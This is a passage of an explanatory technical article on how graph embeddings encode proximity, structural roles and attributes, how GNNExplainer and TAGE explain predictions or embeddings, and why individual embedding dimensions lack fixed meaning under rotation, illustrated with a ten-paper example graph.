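# Explaining what a learned embedding encodes: whole vectors, single dimensions and predictions

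## Embeddings and the three kinds of information they hold

An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a trained model assigns to an item, such as a word, a paper or a member of a social network, so that similar items receive similar vectors. Each number is one dimension. An embedding with 64 dimensions places its item at a point in a 64-dimensional space, and the item's position is where that point lies relative to the points of other items. Embeddings are common because prediction methods can use them directly, but a person cannot tell from the 64 numbers why two items are close together. Researchers have tried to explain predictions made from embeddings, single dimensions, and the position of the whole vector. Each kind of explanation depends on an idea of what an embedding can contain, and much of that idea comes from work on graphs.

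### A graph of ten papers

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each joining two nodes. In a citation graph, for example, the nodes are papers, and an edge joins two papers when one cites the other. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) used three citation graphs that recur throughout this literature: Cora (2,708 papers), CiteSeer (3,327) and PubMed (19,717). They ignored the direction of the citations and gave each paper a record of the words in it. Data attached to a node, such as this record, are called the node's attributes.

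The graph below follows the same pattern but is small enough to work through by hand. It has ten papers and, for simplicity, one keyword per paper. A node's degree is its number of edges, and a triangle is a set of three nodes that all link to each other.

| Node | Neighbours | Degree | Triangles | Word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | L1, L2, L3, L4 | 4 | 2 | gene |
| L1 | L, L2 | 2 | 1 | network |
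| L2 | L, L1 | 2 | 1 | gene |
| L3 | L, L4 | 2 | 1 | gene |
| L4 | L, L3, R4 | 3 | 1 | gene |
| R | R1, R2, R3, R4 | 4 | 2 | market |
| R1 | R, R2 | 2 | 1 | market |
| R2 | R, R1 | 2 | 1 | market |
| R3 | R, R4 | 2 | 1 | market |
| R4 | R, R3, L4 | 3 | 1 | network |

*On Proximity and Structural Role-based Embeddings in Networks* (Rossi, Jin and colleagues, 2019) defines a community as a set of nodes with more connections inside the set than outside. The five L papers form a community because six edges connect them to each other and only one, from L4 to R4, leads out. The R papers form a second community with the same structure. L and R are the hubs.

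Two papers in this graph can be alike in three ways. The first is proximity. L and L1 are close because an edge joins them, although L is a hub, L1 is not, and they have no word in common. The second is structural similarity. L and R are three steps apart and have different words, but they play the same role because each is the centre of its community. This kind of similarity does not depend on distance. Rossi and colleagues point out that two nodes can share a role even if they are in disconnected parts of a graph or in different graphs. The third is similarity in attributes. L1 and R4 have the same word but little else in common.

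*TACENR* (Papanikou and Pitoura, 2026) uses this threefold division and gives measures for each part. For proximity, it lists shortest-path distance and personalized PageRank, which measures how often a random walk that keeps restarting at one node visits another. Its structural features include degree, the average degree of the neighbours, and the clustering coefficient, which is the share of pairs of a node's neighbours that are linked to each other (2 of 6 pairs for L, 1 of 1 for L1).

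Real graphs rarely separate the three kinds of information as neatly as these pairs do. Nodes with similar attributes often link to each other (homophily), so a community of papers usually also shares a vocabulary, as eight of the ten papers here do. *Multi-Scale Attributed Node Embedding* (Rozemberczki, Allen and Sarkar, 2021) adds that distant nodes can have similar attributes around them, and that this may itself indicate a shared role.

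### Measuring closeness

"Close" needs a measure. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between two vectors. Cosine similarity compares directions only:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Here a·b is the dot product, which multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. Cosine similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.

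Euclidean distance and cosine similarity can disagree about which neighbour is nearest. For example, suppose a = (1, 2), b = (2, 4) and c = (2, 1). By distance, c is nearer to a, at 1.41 compared with 2.24 for b. By cosine similarity, b is nearer, because it points in the same direction as a and so has a similarity of 1, compared with 0.8 for c. The two measures always agree if every vector has length 1. Anyone who describes two embeddings as close should therefore say which measure they used.

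### node2vec: random walks

An encoder is the model, or the part of a model, that turns an input into an embedding. Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Representation Learning on Graphs*, describe a procedure that most node encoders share. The designer picks a measure of similarity between nodes in a graph, then trains the encoder until a simple function of two nodes' embeddings, usually the dot product, reproduces their similarity. What it means for two embeddings to be close therefore depends heavily on which measure the designer picked.

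In node2vec that choice is how often two nodes turn up on the same short walk. Grover and Leskovec (2016), in *node2vec*, took the idea from language models that learn a word's vector by predicting the words around it. The method starts at a node, moves to a random neighbour, moves again, and writes down the nodes it passes. In their experiments they ran ten walks of length 80 from every node and learned 128 dimensions. Each walk then serves as a sentence. For a node u, the model gives every node n a probability of appearing near u,

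$$\Pr(n\mid u)=\frac{\exp(z_n\cdot z_u)}{\sum_{v}\exp(z_v\cdot z_u)}$$

where z stands for a node's embedding and the sum runs over all nodes. Training adjusts the embeddings to make the observed neighbours probable. (The full sum is expensive, so in practice a random sample of nodes replaces it.)

In the ten-paper graph, a random walk that starts at L, with every neighbour equally likely at each step, has a 1/4 chance of being at L1 after one step. It needs at least three steps to reach R, and has a 1/36 chance of being there after three. About 78% of five-step walks from L never leave the left community. L therefore shares far more contexts with L1 to L4 than with R, so training moves its embedding towards theirs.

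Two parameters, *p* and *q*, bias the walk. Suppose it has just gone from L to L4. The next step has weight 1/*p* for returning to L, weight 1 for moving to L3, which is also a neighbour of L, and weight 1/*q* for crossing to R4, which is not a neighbour of L. With *p* = 1, the walk crosses to R4 half the time when *q* = 0.5 and a fifth of the time when *q* = 2.

Grover and Leskovec argued that this setting lets node2vec capture roles as well as communities. They embedded the 77 characters of *Les Misérables*, using a network with an edge between characters who appear together, and then grouped the embeddings. At *q* = 0.5, the groups matched the novel's subplots. At *q* = 2, one group held characters who bridge subplots, and another held mostly peripheral characters.

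Later work gives good reason to doubt the claim about roles. Rossi and colleagues object that the walks record node identities and mostly stay within a community, whatever roles its members play. The training objective does not reward similar vectors for L and R, whose contexts barely overlap. *struc2vec* (2017) tested node2vec on a barbell graph, two dense groups joined by a chain, and found that it missed the matching roles under several settings of *p* and *q*. *ffstruc2vec* (2025) reports the same failure on a network made of two mirrored copies of a karate club's friendships. The *Les Misérables* grouping is one small case, and its bridging characters may have been near each other in the network. It is therefore safer to read node2vec as encoding proximity.

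The method uses only edges, so the word that L1 and R4 share cannot affect the vectors. A paper added after training has no embedding until someone retrains the model.

### role2vec: structural roles

*Learning Role-based Graph Embeddings* (Ahmed, Rossi and colleagues, 2018) keeps the walks but records each node's type instead of its identity. Its method, role2vec, first describes each node by structural features, such as how many triangles and other small patterns it belongs to. It then sorts the nodes into types, either by combining the feature values directly or by clustering them. Training on the resulting sequences of types produces one vector per type.

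With degree and triangle count as features, the ten papers fall into three types: the hubs L and R, the bridge ends L4 and R4, and the six ordinary members. L and R now have the same vector, so the distance between them is zero. But L1 and R1 also share a vector, so the embedding no longer shows which community a paper belongs to. If every node had its own type, role2vec would reduce to an ordinary random-walk method. Types can also be defined using attributes, but here "gene" and "market" would split the two hubs again.

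Ahmed and colleagues present the types as a way to carry embeddings over to new graphs. Chenebaux (2026), in *RoleWalk*, partly disagrees because role2vec learns its coordinates on one graph, so the same neighbourhood can receive different coordinates in two graphs. RoleWalk avoids this by using a fixed rule, with no training, to compute a node's vector from its surroundings within a set radius.

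The contrast between proximity and roles is also less absolute in theory than the two methods suggest. In *On the Equivalence between Positional Node Embeddings and Structural Graph Representations*, Srinivasan and Ribeiro (2019) prove that both kinds of representation can perform the same tasks, and compare their relation to that between a distribution and samples from it. Rossi and colleagues reply that the proof uses definitions that differ from the usual ones. The result concerns which tasks are achievable, so it doesn't change the distance between L and R in a given node2vec embedding.

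### Graph neural networks: averaging over neighbours

A graph neural network (GNN) starts from the attributes. Every node's first vector is its attribute vector, and each layer of the network replaces it with a mixture of the node's own vector and those of its neighbours. In the simplest version, which Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, give as a variant of their encoder GraphSAGE, one layer is

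$$h_v^{(k)}=\sigma\Big(W^{(k)}\cdot\text{mean}\big(\{h_v^{(k-1)}\}\cup\{h_u^{(k-1)}: u\in N(v)\}\big)\Big)$$

Here h_v is the current vector of node v, N(v) is the set of its neighbours, W is a matrix learned during training, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative values to zero. After two layers, a node's vector depends on everything within two steps of it.

The ten papers show the effect if we leave out W and σ. We write "gene" as (1, 0, 0), "market" as (0, 1, 0) and "network" as (0, 0, 1). Averaging L's vector with those of L1 to L4 gives (0.8, 0, 0.2), because four of these five vectors are "gene" and one is "network". The same averaging gives (0.67, 0, 0.33) for L1, (0, 0.8, 0.2) for R, and (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) for R4, which has a neighbour in each community.

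| Pair | What they share | Distance before | Distance after | Cosine before | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L and L1 | an edge | 1.41 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.98 |
| L and R | a role | 1.41 | 1.13 | 0 | 0.06 |
| L1 and R4 | a word | 0 | 0.66 | 1 | 0.55 |

One round of averaging brings the vectors of the two linked papers almost together and moves the vectors of the two papers with the same word apart. The vectors now encode proximity, although no step measured it. Rossi and colleagues classify GNNs as encoders of proximity for this reason. They also prove that endless averaging would give all nodes of a connected graph the same vector, excluding graphs whose edges run only between two separate groups.

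Their classification depends on the input, though. When nodes have no attributes, users often supply each node's degree instead. L and R then start with the same number, as do their mirrored neighbours, so no choice of W can separate L from R. *Position-aware Graph Neural Networks* (2019) states the general rule that, without attributes, standard GNNs give nodes in symmetric positions identical embeddings. The same encoder therefore places L near L1 when it receives words, but gives L and R the same embedding when it receives degrees.

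The three GNNs that appear most often in this literature differ in how they combine neighbours' vectors. The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling takes a weighted sum in which a neighbour with many edges counts for less. GraphSAGE draws a fixed-size random sample of neighbours and, in its main form, places the node's own vector alongside the summary of its neighbours instead of blending the two. This helps preserve the difference between roles. A plain average of a node's degree and its neighbours' degrees is 2.6 for the hub L and 2.67 for the member L1, so the two look almost the same, whereas GraphSAGE's layer would start from (4, 2.25) for L and (2, 3) for L1. *Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017) proposed the graph attention network (GAT), which computes a separate weight for each neighbour from the two nodes' vectors, so that training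 can make one citation count for more than another.

GNNs can in principle also encode finer structure. Hamilton and colleagues prove that if every node has distinct features, some setting of GraphSAGE's parameters approximates all clustering coefficients in a graph to any precision. They do not show that training finds this setting.

### One embedding, many tasks

A GNN can learn its embeddings for one task, such as predicting a paper's field, but often it learns them without a specific task. node2vec's objective includes no task, and one version of GraphSAGE just rewards similar vectors for nodes that appear together on short walks. This saves work because a team computes the vectors once and others use them for downstream tasks, such as classifying nodes or recommending new links. Hamilton and colleagues designed the task-free version of GraphSAGE for settings where a service or a stored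 collection supplies embeddings to later applications.

GraphSAGE was less accurate when trained without a specific task. On a graph of 302,424 biology papers, the best task-free version predicted a paper's field with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.798, against 0.839 for the version trained on that task. The gap was wider on protein networks, at 0.502 against 0.612. The same experiments suggest that text and connections hold different information. On the biology papers, abstracts and degrees alone gave 0.575, and DeepWalk, a forerunner of node2vec with unbiased walks, gave 0.565. The two together gave 0.701.

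Reusing an embedding is convenient only when the information it holds suits the new purpose. A reader of L who looks up the nearest papers in a node2vec embedding gets L1 to L4, which is probably what a literature search needs. In a role2vec embedding, the same reader gets R, a paper on another subject that is equally central in its own field. Rossi and colleagues therefore recommend proximity-based embeddings where neighbours tend to share a label, and role-based ones where they do not. Someone who has only the vectors, with no record of the encoder and its inputs, cannot tell from a short distance which kind of embedding they have.

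## Deciding what to explain: a prediction, a dimension or a position

An explanation of an embedding has to be about one of three quantities. Let f be the encoder, and f(x) the embedding of an item x. Let D be a task model, a second, usually smaller model that takes an embedding and returns an answer, such as a paper's field.

- The prediction is D(f(x)), the task model's answer for x.
- A dimension is f_j(x), the j-th number in the embedding of x.
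- The position is where f(x) lies relative to the embeddings f(y) of the other items.

A prediction or a dimension is a single value, so it is clear when it has changed, but a change in position has to be defined. Kang, Han and Park (2024), in *UNR-Explainer*, use the k nearest neighbours of x, the k items whose embeddings are closest to f(x) in Euclidean distance. Removing an edge from the graph changes the position of x if it changes that set. They rejected the simpler rule that any change in f(x) counts, because almost any edge would then qualify as an explanation. Papanikou and Pitoura define position by the similarity of x to other nodes, using a version of cosine similarity that weights some dimensions more than others. Under their definition, a small movement can matter even if x keeps the same neighbours.

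### Predictions and positions can change independently

Suppose embeddings have two dimensions and the task model uses only the first, outputting "yes" if it is positive and "no" otherwise. Three items lie at (1.8, 0), (2, 0.3) and (2.2, 0), and three more at (1.8, 5), (2, 4.7) and (2.2, 5). The table shows what happens when another item moves.

| Move | Distance moved | Cosine of old and new vector | Answer |
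|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) to (2, 5) | 5 | 0.37 | stays "yes" |
| (0.1, 0) to (−0.1, 0) | 0.2 | −1 | flips to "no" |
| (0.1, 5) to (−0.1, 5) | 0.2 | 0.999 | flips to "no" |

The first move replaces all three nearest neighbours but leaves the prediction unchanged. An explanation of the prediction would not capture this change, and neither would an explanation of the first dimension. The second move flips the prediction and covers a distance of only 0.2, but it is the largest possible move by cosine similarity because it reverses the vector's direction. The third move also flips the prediction, though it is small by both measures.

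Position also differs from the other two targets because it can change while the node's own embedding stays the same. In the ten-paper graph, with one round of averaging as the encoder, as before, L1's embedding is (0.67, 0, 0.33), where the first number is the share of "gene" among L1 and its neighbours. Deleting the edge between L and L2 doesn't change this embedding, because L1 is not an endpoint of that edge, so any task model that takes it as input must give the same prediction. But the deletion does change the embeddings of L and L2, and therefore their distances from L1.

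| Paper | Distance from L1 before | Distance from L1 after |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0 | 0.24 |
| L4 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| L | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| L3 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

L2 drops from first place to third. A node's position therefore depends on both its own embedding and those of other nodes, and an edge can affect that position without changing the node's own vector. Kang and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their analysis of GraphSAGE, where a node's neighbours can change because the node moves or because they do.

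### GNNExplainer: the standard explanation of a prediction

Most methods for explaining GNNs explain a prediction. In a table of fifteen methods, Papanikou and Pitoura list ten that explain a label, three that explain a dimension and two that explain the whole embedding. The best known of the ten is GNNExplainer. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues introduced it in *GNNExplainer* (2019) as a way to explain any GNN's prediction by a small part of the graph. In their example, a GNN predicts that a person will take up basketball, and the explanation is the person's links to friends who enjoy ball games.

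The method looks for a subgraph G_S, with node attributes X_S, that has the highest mutual information with the prediction Y:

$$MI(Y,(G_S,X_S))=H(Y)-H(Y\mid G=G_S,X=X_S)$$

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is constant for a trained model, so the best subgraph is the one that gives the least uncertain prediction when used as the model's only input. There are too many subgraphs to try each one, so GNNExplainer gives every edge a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to keep the probability of the model's original prediction high. Penalties reduce the total weight and push each weight towards 0 or 1. A similar set of weights selects attributes.

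For example, suppose a task model takes the first number of L1's embedding as the probability that L1 is about genetics. The probability is 0.67 with both of L1's edges and 0.5 with either edge alone. With neither edge it is 0, because L1's own word is "network". Removing one edge raises the loss, minus the logarithm of the probability, from 0.41 to 0.69, so both edges stay in the explanation if the size penalty is small.

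He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, found that GNNExplainer's result is often close to that of a simple rule. It keeps an edge if strengthening the edge always raises the score of the predicted class, and drops it if strengthening it always lowers the score. They call it a strong condition that an edge always moves the score in the same direction, but found that it held surprisingly often in practice. A low weight is therefore ambiguous. L's edge to L1 lowers L's share of "gene" from 1 to 0.8, so it counts against the prediction, but its weight would be low just like that of an edge with no effect. He and colleagues also describe the evidence on GNN explainers in general as mixed, since existing methods barely beat a random choice of edges on some datasets.

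GNNExplainer has to run again for every node and every task. That is acceptable for one disputed prediction, but it takes a lot of computation when many tasks share an embedding.

### TAGE: separating the encoder from the task

*Task-Agnostic Graph Explanations* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proposes TAGE to avoid this extra computation in two situations. In the first, one GNN makes predictions for many tasks. With M tasks and N items, GNNExplainer needs M × N separate optimisations. The later PGExplainer needs only M, because it trains a network to score edges for all items at once. The paper's example is ToxCast, a collection of toxicity tests on molecules, for which it counts 167 tasks and therefore 167 explainers. *MoleculeNet* (Wu, Ramsundar and colleagues, 2017) lists 617 tasks for the full collection, which strengthens the case for a single explainer. The lower figure may come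 from a split like the one in *UniMatch* (2025), which holds back 167 of the 617 tasks for testing.

In the second situation, the embedding comes before its downstream tasks, so an explainer that needs a downstream task cannot be used. Xie and colleagues argue that explanations of the artificial task used to train the encoder, such as reconstructing the graph, would not carry over to the downstream tasks, which have little to do with the training task.

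TAGE therefore splits the explanation in the same place as the model. One part explains the task model by identifying which dimensions matter to it. The other explains the encoder by identifying which edges matter to those dimensions. The two parts are connected by a list of weights, one per dimension, which Xie and colleagues call the condition vector, p.

**From the task to the condition vector.** This step needs no training. It takes the gradient of the task model's highest class probability with respect to the embedding, which shows how much that probability would change with a small increase in each dimension. Normalising the gradient and replacing negative entries with zero gives the condition vector p. For the task model that reads only the first of two dimensions, p is proportional to (1, 0) when the answer is "yes".

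Setting negative entries to zero can discard a dimension that matters to the prediction. Suppose a dimension has the value −3 and the task model multiplies it by −1. The dimension adds 3 to the score of the predicted class, but its gradient is negative, so its weight in p is zero.

**From the condition vector to the edges.** A small neural network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) gives each edge between nodes i and j a score:

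$$w_{ij}=\mathrm{MLP}\big([z_i;z_j;z_t]\otimes a(Wp)\big)$$

Here z_i and z_j are the embeddings of the nodes at the edge's two ends, and z_t is the embedding of the node being explained. The brackets mean that the three vectors are joined end to end, W is a learned matrix that maps p to the length of the joined vector, a is a simple nonlinear function, and ⊗ is element-by-element multiplication. The score includes z_t because the same edge can matter for one node and not for another. When the task concerns a whole graph, such as a molecule, the formula omits z_t. Edges whose scores pass a threshold form the explanation.

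### Training the edge scorer without a task

Training involves no task model, so there is no gradient to use as p. Xie and colleagues instead draw p at random from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. At the scale they used for molecules, 0.2, half of all draws lie within 0.14 of zero and one in twenty lies more than 0.6 away. They chose this distribution because task models usually depend heavily on a few dimensions and hardly at all on the rest, and the gradients in their own data had this shape.

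For each random p, the scorer selects a subgraph, and the encoder computes a second embedding from that subgraph alone. The aim is to maximise the mutual information between the original embedding and the new one, after multiplying both by p. Mutual information is hard to compute, so a contrastive loss stands in for it. This kind of loss pulls matching pairs together and pushes other pairs apart. Let z_i be the original embedding of node i, and z̃_j the embedding of node j from its subgraph. Their weighted agreement is

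$$s_{ij}=(p\otimes z_i)\cdot(p\otimes\tilde z_j)=\sum_k p_k^2\,z_{i,k}\,\tilde z_{j,k}$$

and the loss for a batch of N nodes is

$$-\frac1N\sum_i\log\sigma(s_{ii})-\frac1{N^2-N}\sum_{i\neq j}\log\big(1-\sigma(s_{ij})\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first term is small when each node's subgraph reproduces its own embedding, and the second when the subgraph does not also reproduce the embeddings of other nodes. (The paper prints this formula without the minus signs, which would reverse its effect.) A further term penalises large subgraphs. For their largest dataset, Xie and colleagues used a related contrastive loss, InfoNCE.

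Whether a subgraph is a good explanation depends on the weights p. Suppose a node has the embedding (2, 5) and a candidate subgraph gives it (2, 0). With p = (1, 0), the agreement between the two embeddings is 4, the same as that of the original embedding with itself. With p = (0, 1), the agreement is 0, compared with 25 for the original embedding with itself. So the subgraph explains the first dimension perfectly but doesn't explain the second at all.

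### How well TAGE explains predictions

Xie and colleagues tested TAGE on molecules, proteins and an online store's shopping network. In each case they trained an encoder without labels, froze it, and then trained a small model for each task. They trained the molecular encoder on two million molecules. The protein tasks covered the first five of 121 protein functions. The shopping network had 5.86 million nodes and 63 million edges, and its tasks were to detect fraudulent buyers, sellers and reviews.

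They measured fidelity, the average fall in the probability of a class after removing the parts of the graph that the explainer marked as important, so a higher score is better. They kept the explanations roughly the same size for the comparison.

| Task | PGExplainer, trained on this task | PGExplainer, trained on another task | TAGE, trained on no task |
|---|---|---|---|
| BACE (enzyme inhibition) | 0.252 | −0.151 to 0.026 | 0.378 |
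| HIV (blocking replication) | 0.473 | −0.060 to 0.013 | 0.595 |
| BBBP (entering the brain) | 0.182 | −0.252 to 0.001 | 0.193 |
| SIDER (side effects) | 0.444 | −0.009 to 0.012 | 0.521 |
| Protein task 0 | 0.184 | −0.005 to 0.034 | 0.271 |
| Protein task 1 | 0.197 | 0.008 to 0.046 | 0.300 |
| Protein task 2 | 0.345 | 0.001 to 0.097 | 0.499 |
| Protein task 3 | 0.262 | −0.015 to 0.075 | 0.289 |
| Protein task 4 | 0.242 | −0.021 to 0.223 | 0.330 |
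| Buyers | 0.201 | 0.173 to 0.174 | 0.271 |
| Sellers | 0.325 | 0.113 to 0.547 | 0.652 |
| Reviews | 0.231 | 0.126 to 0.418 | 0.569 |

TAGE has the highest score in every row. On molecules and proteins, PGExplainer is close to useless outside the task it was trained on, which supports the argument that it needs one explainer per task. On the shopping data, however, the PGExplainer trained on buyers explained sellers better than the one trained on sellers (0.547 against 0.325), and the same happened with reviews. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that explainers do not transfer, and it suggests that the seller and review explainers were poorly trained. On sellers, TAGE leads the best PGExplainer by about 0.1, compared with 0.33 for the one trained on sellers.

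It is surprising that a task-agnostic explainer beats one built for the task. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the task models, which can produce similar predictions from very different embeddings, as with (2, 0) and (2, 5) above. A subgraph that preserves the prediction may have an embedding quite unlike the original, so matching embeddings is a stricter training objective than matching predictions. This explanation is plausible, though they did not test it separately. They did test whether TAGE did better only because it had learned from more molecules. When they trained it only on the dataset for each task, it still beat PGExplainer on all four tasks, scoring 0.402 on BACE and 0.541 on HIV.

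Some of the leads are small. Scores vary widely between items, with a standard deviation of 0.161 around TAGE's 0.193 on BBBP. The advantage also depends on the size of the explanation. On BACE, TAGE scored 0.335 against PGExplainer's 0.252 at the strictest of four size settings, but 0.531 against 0.516 at the loosest. For every method, the reported fidelity covers only the better explained of the two classes. Xie and colleagues adopted this rule because the learned baselines often explained only one class well, but as a result, none of the scores measures performance on an arbitrary item.

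The saving in time is much clearer. On the protein data, PGExplainer took 7,117 seconds to train for each task, while TAGE trained only once, in 1,405 seconds. TAGE then took longer to explain the predictions, at 583 seconds per task against 427 for PGExplainer. The estimated totals for all 121 tasks are 28 days for GNNExplainer, 10.7 days for PGExplainer and 20 hours for TAGE.

TAGE needs embeddings as input, so someone who can see only a system's answers would first have to build an imitation of the encoder. Like any explainer trained in advance, TAGE can also perform poorly on data unlike its training data.

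### Which target does TAGE explain?

Papanikou and Pitoura classify TAGE as a method for explaining dimensions, and it can be used that way. If p is 1 for one dimension and 0 for the rest, TAGE returns the edges that matter to that dimension. Xie and colleagues did this for pairs of dimensions in several molecules and found that TAGE highlighted different parts of the molecule for different dimensions. Those examples are only pictures, and they don't settle whether a single dimension has any meaning to explain.

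But the classification is too narrow. When p is a gradient, TAGE explains a prediction, and all the fidelity scores above measure how well it does this. When p weights all dimensions equally, the objective covers them all at once, so TAGE explains the whole vector. Kang and colleagues treated it this way when they ran it without its task stage as a baseline for explaining a node's neighbours, where it did poorly.

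There are two reasons to be careful with equal weights. First, random draws from a Laplace distribution almost never give all dimensions the same weight, so the scorer has had little training on such vectors. Second, an explanation that preserves a node's vector may not preserve its position. In the ten-paper graph, deleting the edge between L and L2 leaves L1's vector intact, so a method that compares L1's embedding before and after the deletion has no basis for marking that edge, even though the edge determines which paper is nearest to L1. TAGE's contrastive loss does involve other nodes, but they are a random batch that may not include any of L1's neighbours.

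Task explainers can also be adapted more directly to explain the whole vector. *Score-Based Explainability for Graph Representations* (Hajiramezanali et al., 2024) presents grXAI, a wrapper that makes existing explainers search for the subgraph most responsible for a graph's whole embedding.

### Choosing a target for a particular user

Someone contesting a decision needs an explanation of the prediction. A seller whom a model has flagged for fraud wants to know what led to the flag, and *Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values* (2025) uses GNNExplainer for this purpose. The seller may also want to know what would remove the flag. The thesis *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022) notes that most GNN explainers return the subgraph most relevant to a prediction, whereas a counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would alter it.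 *COMBINEX* (2025) looks for such changes in both edges and attributes. Kang and colleagues give the example of a rejected loan applicant, who can learn from a counterfactual what to do next and can choose between options if given several. They add that this is hard to reproduce for positions, because without a label there is no obvious outcome to aim for. A list of the seller's nearest neighbours would be a poor substitute, since a seller close to the threshold can cross it and keep the same neighbours.

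An auditor of a shared embedding has a different problem, because some of the tasks may not exist yet. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether customers' embeddings reveal where they live. If that information is in the second dimension and every current task model uses only the first, no number of explained predictions will reveal it, but a team could later build a model that uses it. The auditor should therefore explain the whole vector or the position, and turn to single dimensions only after checking that they can be interpreted. TAGE is also useful for the tasks that do exist, since explaining each new one takes minutes instead of hours.

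An engineer debugging similarity search should explain the position, using the same distance measure and number of results as the search itself. The similarity between the query and a puzzling result may not account for that result's rank, which also depends on the other results. For example, when the edge between L and L2 disappears, L4 rises from second place to joint first in a search for papers like L1, although its distance from L1 is still 0.12. L4 rises because L2 has moved away, which the engineer will find only by looking at the competing results as well. If the similarity score itself looks wrong, the right tools are GNNExplainer and gradient methods, which *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Node Similarity on Graphs* (2024) applies to this kind of score.

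## Testing whether a single dimension has a meaning of its own

Rotating the axes of an embedding changes all its numbers but leaves the items in the same positions relative to each other. A single dimension therefore has a meaning of its own only if something in training favoured its axis over other directions in the space. For many embeddings there is no reason to expect this, but it can be tested.

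### The rotation argument

Let X be a table with one embedding per row. Rotating the embeddings means multiplying X by a matrix W for which WWᵀ is the identity matrix. The dot products between all pairs of items are the entries of XXᵀ, and after the rotation they are

$$(XW)(XW)^\top = XWW^\top X^\top = XX^\top$$

Replacing X with XW changes no dot products, so it changes no lengths, distances or cosine similarities either. *Learning Submanifolds for Subsequent Inference on Random Dot Product Graphs, Part 1* (2026) applies this algebra to a statistical model in which the probability of an edge is the dot product of the two nodes' hidden positions. X and XW give every edge the same probability, so it is impossible to tell from a graph, however large, which of them produced it.

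The same applies to a trained embedding if the loss depends only on dot products or distances. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (2024) states as a theorem that any rotation of an optimal solution is then also optimal. node2vec meets this condition because its probabilities depend on the embeddings only through dot products. Two runs can therefore produce equally good embeddings with different axes. This is also true of a GNN trained with such a loss if its last step is multiplication by a learned matrix, because rotating that matrix rotates the embeddings. Downstream tasks don't favor particular axes either if the task model starts from weighted sums of the dimensions, because rotating its weights to match the embedding gives exactly the same predictions.

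These changes usually preserve the distances between points, and therefore their relative positions. *A statistical interpretation of spectral embedding* (2017) describes an exception, a graph model whose product subtracts the terms for some dimensions, as in a₁b₁ − a₂b₂. Some transformations preserve this product but change distances. For example, one takes (1, 0) to (1.25, 0.75) and (2, 0) to (2.5, 1.5). The product of the two points stays 2, but the distance between them grows from 1 to 1.46. Distance is therefore partly arbitrary in embeddings of this kind, and the paper advises against distance-based methods such as K-means clustering.

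### Four papers on two sets of axes

Suppose an embedding of the ten-paper graph has one axis for degree (1 for high, −1 for low) and one for community (1 for left, −1 for right). The table shows the hubs L and R and the ordinary members L1 and R1, and its last two columns give their coordinates after a 45-degree rotation.

| Paper | Degree axis | Community axis | First rotated axis | Second rotated axis |
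|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| R | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| L1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| R1 | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

The first rotated axis is (degree + community)/√2, and the second is (community − degree)/√2. Each has a correlation of 0.71 with degree, ignoring the sign. The square of the correlation is the share of variance explained, so each axis explains half the variance in degree. Together they still explain all of it, because subtracting the second axis from the first and dividing by √2 gives back every paper's degree.

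The dilution is worse with more dimensions. Suppose an embedding has 64 uncorrelated dimensions of equal variance, and one of them is degree. After a random rotation, the 64 new axes together still explain all the variance in degree, so each explains 1/64 (1.6%) on average, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.125. The axis that explains the most will typically explain around 10%. Someone who searches for a "degree dimension" will therefore find one, but the relationship will be weak and due to chance.

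### How a dimension-by-dimension reading misleads

In the 64-dimensional case, an auditor who checks one dimension at a time sees only weak correlations and may conclude that the embedding does not encode degree, although a regression on all 64 dimensions recovers it exactly. The same mistake would be serious if the auditor were checking whether customers' embeddings reveal where they live.

The four papers show how a label can be partly right. The first rotated axis is highest for L and lowest for R1. Someone looking at these extremes could equally well call it "hubs" or "left community". L1 and R both have the value 0, although they differ in degree and community.

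A dimension's label may also stop applying after retraining. If the axes have rotated, the old label for dimension 17 is no evidence of what dimension 17 encodes in the new version, even if every item still has the same neighbours.

Correctly labelling the dimensions is not enough to explain why two items are close. On the original axes, L is at squared distance 4 from both L1 and R, but the distance to L1 comes entirely from degree and the distance to R entirely from community. The labels are the same for both pairs, so an explanation also needs each dimension's contribution to the distance between the two items. These contributions depend on the axes too. After the rotation, each dimension contributes 2 to both squared distances, so the breakdown no longer distinguishes the pairs. Papanikou and Pitoura's weighted cosine similarity gives each dimension its own weight, so the similarity itself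 depends on the axes.

### A test on disentangled autoencoders

One possible remedy is to train the encoder so that each dimension follows a single factor. An autoencoder has an encoder that compresses the input into a few numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the input from them. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder gives a mean and a spread for each dimension, and the decoder receives a random draw from the resulting distributions. Disentangled VAEs are also trained to keep the dimensions separate. The β-VAE penalises departures from independent normal distributions, and a higher penalty weight, β, is meant to separate the factors more strongly. The TC-VAE penalises statistical dependence between dimensions.

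Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, tested whether this helps a person identify what each dimension does. They used MNIST, which contains images of handwritten digits, and dSprites, which contains images of simple shapes generated from known factors such as position and scale. The embeddings had three dimensions for MNIST and six for dSprites. For each dataset they trained 120 models, 20 of each type at each value of β (1, 5 and 10).

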